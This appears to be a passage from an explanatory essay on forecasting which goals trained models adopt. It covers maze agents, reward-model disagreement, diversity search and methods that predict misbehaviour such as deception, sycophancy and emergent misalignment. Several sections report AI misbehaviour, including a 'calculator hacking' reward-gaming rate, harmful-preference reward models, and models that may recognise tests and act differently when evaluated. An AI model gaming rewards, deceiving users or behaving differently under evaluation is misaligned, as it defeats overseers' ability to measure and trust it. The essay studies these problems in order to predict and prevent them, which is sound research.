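To look for rarer behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. One agent, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

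One occurrence in 512 runs gives only a rough estimate of the true frequency, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. The researchers also found these agents by searching through 22 measurements of each one, and more measurements give an agent more ways to look unusual. They list nine unusual agents from this group, not counting one that they dismiss as a statistical artefact. Nearly 2% of runs therefore showed some kind of odd behaviour, though particular kinds were much rarer.

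If a goal occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the number of runs must satisfy

$$n\geq\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With p = 1/500, this gives 1,497 runs. The table also shows computing time, at 40 GPU minutes per run for the simplified maze and 40 GPU hours for the original.

| Frequency of the goal | Runs needed | Simplified maze | Original maze |
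|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 39 GPU hours | 2,360 GPU hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 199 GPU hours | 11,960 GPU hours |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 998 GPU hours | 59,880 GPU hours |

A single occurrence of a goal gives a poor estimate of its frequency. Estimating a frequency of 1 in 500 with a standard error of a fifth of its value would take about 25 occurrences, or 12,500 runs. The tests must also include a situation that reveals the goal. If an experimenter tests a thousand agents only on red lines and yellow gems, the results won't show whether any would choose a green line, though many could.

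A diversity search could find rare goals with far less compute than repeated ordinary training. If it penalized agents for choosing the same objects as ordinary agents, its second run might produce an agent that seeks white gems. But a forecaster couldn't tell from that result whether ordinary training adopts the goal in 1 run in 5, 1 in 500 or never. As with the image collages, the share of diversified models that adopt a goal doesn't estimate the share of ordinary runs that do.

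Repeated ordinary runs can be used to estimate the share of runs that adopt a given goal, but only for the training procedure used. A change of method can make the estimate obsolete, as the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows. If goals are common, ordinary runs are enough to identify them and estimate their probabilities. Goals as rare as Agent-439's may take too many runs to find or measure this way. A forecaster can then say only that such a goal is possible and, after enough runs without seeing it, that it is probably rarer than some limit.

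### Predicting preferences from the training history

An agent's preferences can also be a matter of degree. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) predict how often an agent will choose each of two objects, instead of naming one goal. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had two stages with different goal objects. Some also saw distractor objects that carried no reward. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

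They first asked whether an agent's choices fit a single set of values. They gave each object a score s and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and the first over the third 88% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the 108 agents trained without distractors, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Most preferences were therefore coherent, even though these agents had seen only one object at a time in training.

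Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks, but Langosco and colleagues' agents also used convolutional networks. Differences in the objects, colours or image resolution may explain the opposite results. A forecaster can't assume that the ranking of shape and colour in one maze game will hold in another.

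To predict preferences from the training history, Brown and Young simulate how training changes the value of each feature. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and each stage of training raises the goal object to a target value. Write φ for the goal's features, w for the current latent values, S for a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others, and 1/τ for the target. If training converges without a distractor, the update is

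$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1/\tau-\varphi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\varphi\rVert^2}\,S^{T}\varphi.$$

Suppose the target value is 1, all features are equally easy to learn and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it starts at 0.5 because it is red, and training adds the remaining 0.5, split equally between "red" and "ring". "Red" rises to 0.75 and "ring" reaches 0.25, half of what it would have reached without the first stage. "Cross" stays at 0.5. Brown and Young saw all three effects in their agents: old preferences persisted, repeated features became stronger, and those repeated features held back the learning of new ones.

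The matrix S accounts for differences in how easily the network learns each feature. If "cross" has a strength of 2 and "red" has a strength of 1, a single stage of training on a red cross gives crosses of other colours 80% of the goal's value and red objects of other shapes 20%. S can also represent confusion, where training on one feature changes the value of another.

The model uses 57 fitted parameters, shared by all the agents. After being fitted to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than the alternatives the researchers tried, including a version that used only the last stage. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so most of the predictive success came from information about which goals had appeared.

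This comes closer to a forecast than the CoinRun experiment, since the model predicts the behaviour of agents it wasn't fitted to. It also makes graded predictions. But Brown and Young supplied the features themselves, and they trained each agent with a single seed. The predicted percentages therefore describe a single agent, not the share of seeds, as with the blended in-context strategies. Brown and Young argue that the many related training histories serve a similar role to repeated seeds. These histories may average out chance effects when the model is fitted, but they can't show how much two runs with the same history would differ.

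### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a network trained on human or synthetic preferences to score the language model's answers. Training has to infer the reward itself from these preferences, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that limited preference data can't separate the true reward function from incorrect ones.

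*Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. They agreed substantially less when they were pretrained with different seeds. Language models optimized against one of them became closely tuned to that reward model's particular preferences. In this case, the reward model's training seed can influence which goal the final system pursues.

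In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), researchers trained ten reward heads on the same preferences, on top of one frozen language model. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14. This is hard to interpret on its own because, if a head learns from comparisons between answers, adding 5 to all of that head's scores can change the variance without changing which answer it prefers. A forecaster would also need to know how often the heads ranked two answers differently.

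Reward models and language models can also generalize differently from the same data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained to prefer harmful advice in areas such as medicine and finance. The training data fitted both a narrow preference for bad advice and a general preference for harm. The reward models also preferred harmful answers when the questions were general and open-ended, while a control trained on benign preferences did not. When researchers fine-tuned language models on the same 1,000 pairs of answers, none came close to the reward models' preference for harmful responses.

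The experiment didn't measure variation between seeds, so it can't show how reliably reward models adopt the broad preference. Repeating only the final stage of training could understate that variation, because *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models disagreed more when their pretraining seeds differed than when only their fine-tuning seeds did. A full estimate would require repeating the pretraining as well.

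## What a forecast made before deployment can use

A developer can forecast the adopted goal before training, or after training but before deployment. Before training, there is no model to examine, so the forecast has to give a probability for each hypothesis that a run might adopt. After training, the model has adopted one hypothesis, and the developer can run the model to find out which. A diversity search is then mainly useful for finding inputs worth running the model on.

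### Building a forecast before training

Suppose a developer plans to fine-tune a language model to mark customer messages as urgent. In the training data, every urgent message reports an outage, comes from a business account and is short. No other message has any of these features. The developer wants the model to decide by whether a message reports an outage, but account type and length fit the labels equally well.

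The developer first collects unlabelled messages like those the system will receive, for example from last year's support inbox. These should include combinations that are missing from training, such as a long outage report from a personal account. A diversity search on these messages then produces the candidate rules: A (account type), B (outage) and C (length). These three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of message. The rules agree on the two kinds in the training data and disagree on the other six, which are the separating inputs.

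Next, the developer trains ordinary models with different seeds and compares their answers on the separating inputs with each candidate's. The developer has to set the threshold for a match in advance, say 90% agreement. If the six kinds of input are equally common, a model that follows the majority of the three features agrees with each candidate on only 67% of them, so it counts as "none of these".

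Suppose that 30 of 40 runs match A, 8 match B and 2 match neither. Only the diversity search found C. The raw frequencies would give C a probability of zero, which is too confident, because a hypothesis that 7% of runs adopt has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 40 runs. A standard correction adds one imaginary run to each category. With n real runs, of which $n_i$ fall in category i, and k categories, the forecast is

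$$p_i=\frac{n_i+1}{n+k}.$$

| Hypothesis | Real runs | With one added | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, account type | 30 | 31 | 70% |
| B, outage | 8 | 9 | 20% |
| C, length | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| None of these | 2 | 3 | 7% |

C's 2% comes entirely from the added count. Adding one to every category means assuming, before any runs, that C is as likely as A, B or "none of these". The diversity search doesn't support this assumption, because it shows only that a network can learn C. The assumption also makes the forecast depend on the length of the list. If the search had found ten candidates that no ordinary run adopted, they would get 19% between them and A would fall to 58%, with the same 40 runs. A forecaster could instead make all such candidates share one added count. Another option is to give every category half a count, which would lower C to 1.2%, but 40 runs can't show which choice is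 best.

Leaving C off the list would hardly have changed the forecast, which would have been 72% for A, 21% for B and 7% for the rest. But knowing about C can affect how the developer classifies the runs. If every business message in the test set were short and every personal one long, a model that went by length would look like a match for A. A developer who knows about C can avoid this by including long business messages and short personal ones.

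The last step is to score the forecast on fresh runs of the same procedure. One common score is the average of −ln p, where p is the forecast probability of each run's actual result, and lower scores are better. The table assumes 20 fresh runs, of which 14 match A, 4 match B, 1 matches C and 1 matches nothing on the list.

| Forecast | A | B | C | None | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One added count | 70% | 20% | 2% | 7% | 0.89 |
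| 95% on A, the rest shared equally | 95% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.26 |
| Equal probabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |
| Raw frequencies | 75% | 20% | 0% | 5% | infinite |

A developer who can afford 40 full runs could deploy one of the eight models that learned the outage rule. A forecast is more useful when the planned run is too expensive to repeat and the 40 runs are smaller stand-ins for it. It then matters whether small models adopt the same hypotheses as large ones.

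### Testing the model after training

Once the planned model exists, the developer can learn more about it from a few separating inputs than from the 40 earlier runs. Suppose a model that follows one of the rules gives that rule's answer 95% of the time, while a model that follows none of them is equally likely to give either answer. The developer tests a long message from a business account that reports no outage, which only rule A marks as urgent. If the model also marks it as urgent, the probability of A rises from 70% to 94%. After three such results it is 98.6%, and almost all of the remaining probability is on "none of these".

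This calculation treats the three messages as independent tests, which is optimistic. The model might rely on account type in English and on something else in Spanish, and any number of English messages would miss this. A diversity search such as D-BAT can still help. It could take the trained model as its first model and look for a second one that fits the training data but disagrees with the first on other inputs. The training data doesn't settle the answer on those inputs, so the developer should check what the trained model does there.

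Language models can also suggest tests. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the maze game of Langosco and colleagues, with the cheese near the upper right corner during training. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the game and records of an agent's moves, and asked how the training might fail to teach the goal. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. It also suggested moving the cheese, which provides inputs that separate the two.

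That is an easy way to get a candidate and a test together, but the maze was already a published example of goal misgeneralization, so the answer may have been in GPT-4's training data. The model's output also included other possible flaws, which Nait El Barj and Sautory did not pursue, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the suggestions were useful.

### Selecting a candidate with DivDis

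DivDis chooses among its heads by their accuracy on the inputs where they disagree most. Lee and colleagues measure disagreement on an input by the total difference between the heads' predictions:

$$d(x)=\sum_{i\neq j}\lvert f_i(x)-f_j(x)\rvert.$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is head i's prediction for input x. Most of the experiments used labels for 16 inputs. Few labels are needed because when two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. In the task that paired digits with vehicles, one label was enough to find the better head. When the background or another unintended cue always matched the label in training, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels.

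Labelling a random sample also works, and a person can do it before the search, but it uses up labels on inputs where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues describe a way to choose a head without new labels, using Grad-CAM, a visualization method that shows which parts of an image influence each head. On one training image, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, so a person who knew the vehicle was the intended cue could choose the second head.

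With the customer messages, a few correct labels would lead DivDis to keep a head that follows the outage rule, if it had one. The developer could then deploy the intended rule even though ordinary training adopts it only about 20% of the time. But selecting a head this way doesn't predict what an ordinary run would have learned. Selection also can't recover the intended rule if the search failed to find it, as Benoit and colleagues point out.

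### Unknown deployment inputs

The procedure assumes that the developer already has inputs like those in deployment. Lee and colleagues had them in their benchmarks, where the unlabelled data came from the same source as the test images. The developer of a new product may not know which features that occur together in training will occur separately in use.

If a product has an earlier version, conversations with that version offer a partial solution. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to predict the rate after release. Their study at OpenAI covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

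For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. Where Williams and colleagues could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release with predictions made without looking at the outcome, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its largest error was on a behaviour called calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but which occurred in 35.2.

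The largest errors seem to have come mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and not from a change in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Their method forecasts rates of misbehaviour without identifying the rule behind them. A developer could also search the stored conversations for messages on which the candidates disagree. This would find rare disagreements faster than random sampling, but the developer would have to account for their rarity when estimating how often a problem will occur.

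### From small models to large ones

Using smaller models in place of the planned one could make repeated runs practical. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that changes to the training data generally affect the predictions of large models and models up to 175 times smaller in similar ways. Models 370 times smaller tended to be poor predictors of large models' behaviour. If a small run used 1/175 of the planned run's compute, 40 small runs would together use about 23% as much compute as the planned run.

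The training settings also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) criticizes comparing every dataset on small models with the same fixed settings. It finds that the comparisons carry over to large models much better when the small models are trained with very low learning rates.

Both papers study how a change in training data affects models, which is easier than predicting which of two equally good rules a model will adopt. Two models could respond the same way to extra outage reports but prefer different rules when both the outage rule and the account rule fit. A developer could check whether this preference changes with model size by repeating the 40 runs at two or three sizes. If A's share rose from 50% to 60% to 70% as the models grew, using the smallest models' 50% for the planned run would be a mistake. Even a steady share would be limited evidence about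 a much larger model.

### Unnamed candidates and recognizable tests

Some candidates mean nothing to a person, such as the green-pixel rule of Atanov and colleagues. A forecaster can still use them, because matching a run to a candidate only requires comparing their answers. A person can also judge whether a candidate would do harm from its answers on separating inputs, even if they can't name its rule. This is harder when the rule depends on many features, because a few examples may not show when it will do harm.

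A test can also mislead if the model recognizes it and behaves differently. Separating inputs are especially likely to look like tests, since they combine features that rarely occur together. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of thinking they were being evaluated about as often in simulated conversations as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. This is a reason to draw separating inputs from real conversations rather than invent them. A model could still recognize a test without showing it, and realistic simulation is harder for agents whose tools depend on the state of outside systems.

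### Predictions from the training data

Several methods from 2026 try to predict what a language model will learn without training it first, and one of them could supply candidate hypotheses. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) studied preference datasets, in which each example pairs a better response with a worse one. It used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into many features, to find the features that differed significantly between the better and worse responses. The model might learn to produce any of these differences. Unlike a diversity search, this method gives a person concepts to inspect, but a significant difference in the data doesn't show that the model will learn it.

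Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, predict whether fine-tuning will increase a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The increase has to be statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning. Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
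- how consistently the new dataset pushes towards it, in the judgement of a language model that inspects the data
- the dataset's strongest push towards any misbehaviour
- how often the target model already misbehaves in this way

Chen and colleagues fitted the forecaster to weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets. In 426 test cases, its AUROC was 0.801. AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Frontier language models that read the same kind of information and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

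The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of the cases, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.172. The forecaster's error was roughly a fifth lower than that. When the researchers gave the same four numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the regression, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were again poorly calibrated. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

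The forecaster also outperformed language models that were given information about how weaker models behaved after training on the same data. That is encouraging for methods that make forecasts from the training data, but the researchers measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions and used datasets of only 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

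### Predictions from internal activity

Reading the data may not help when the examples look harmless. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used training examples that made models favour a target, such as pandas or Ronald Reagan, but seemed unrelated to it. They ran the examples through the model before fine-tuning and averaged its internal activity at the end of each example. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answered questions about its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target.

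| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of the increase, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o reading the data detected any of the changes. On the panda data, the method took 449 seconds of GPU time, and fine-tuning took 2,519. However, Wang and colleagues tried a range of multiples and reported the best result as the prediction. In one test with four Reagan examples, a multiple of 2 gave 17.6% and a multiple of 3 gave 0%, so a forecaster would need a rule for choosing the multiple in advance.

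Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also use internal activity. A persona vector is the average difference between a model's activity on responses that show a trait and on responses that show its opposite. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors can predict side effects of training. They trained models on one value at a time, such as one from Anthropic's published constitution, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to 66 values. A rise in adherence to a second value from 60% to 80%, for example, scored 0.5 because it closed half the gap to 100%.

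Training on one value was predicted to help another more if their vectors were more similar. The best methods based on internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. Similarity is the same in both directions, although training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse. This wasn't the main limitation, since Liu and colleagues calculated that a symmetric measure could have reached 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 can help a developer decide which side effects to test first, but it leaves most of the variation in the effects unexplained.

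Predictions from the starting weights can be more accurate about where a change will appear than about what causes it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. A calculation on the weights before fine-tuning correlated at about 0.8 with later shifts across a set of test probes. The relationship was present by step 20 of training and held across three seeds. But the calculation doesn't predict which dataset will cause the shifts, so a developer couldn't use it to choose between two datasets.

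A developer can predict more once training has produced a model. Examples of bad medical advice fit both "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice about everything", and Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far models moved from the first towards the second. They found that the rate of bad behaviour in the training domain largely predicted the rate in another domain:

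$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were −0.5 and b were 0.8, the forecast for the new domain would be 31% when the rate on medical questions is 50%, and 62% when it is 84%.

For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted a and b to four of the five models and predicted the fifth. The median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. Individual models could still depart from the pattern. When the training domain was extreme sports and the test domain was medicine, b was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

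Changing which layers were trained also changed the relationship. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, b was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Changing the learning rate or weight decay mostly moved models along the same line. A developer could therefore reuse a fitted line after changing the learning rate, but would need to fit a new one after changing which layers to train.
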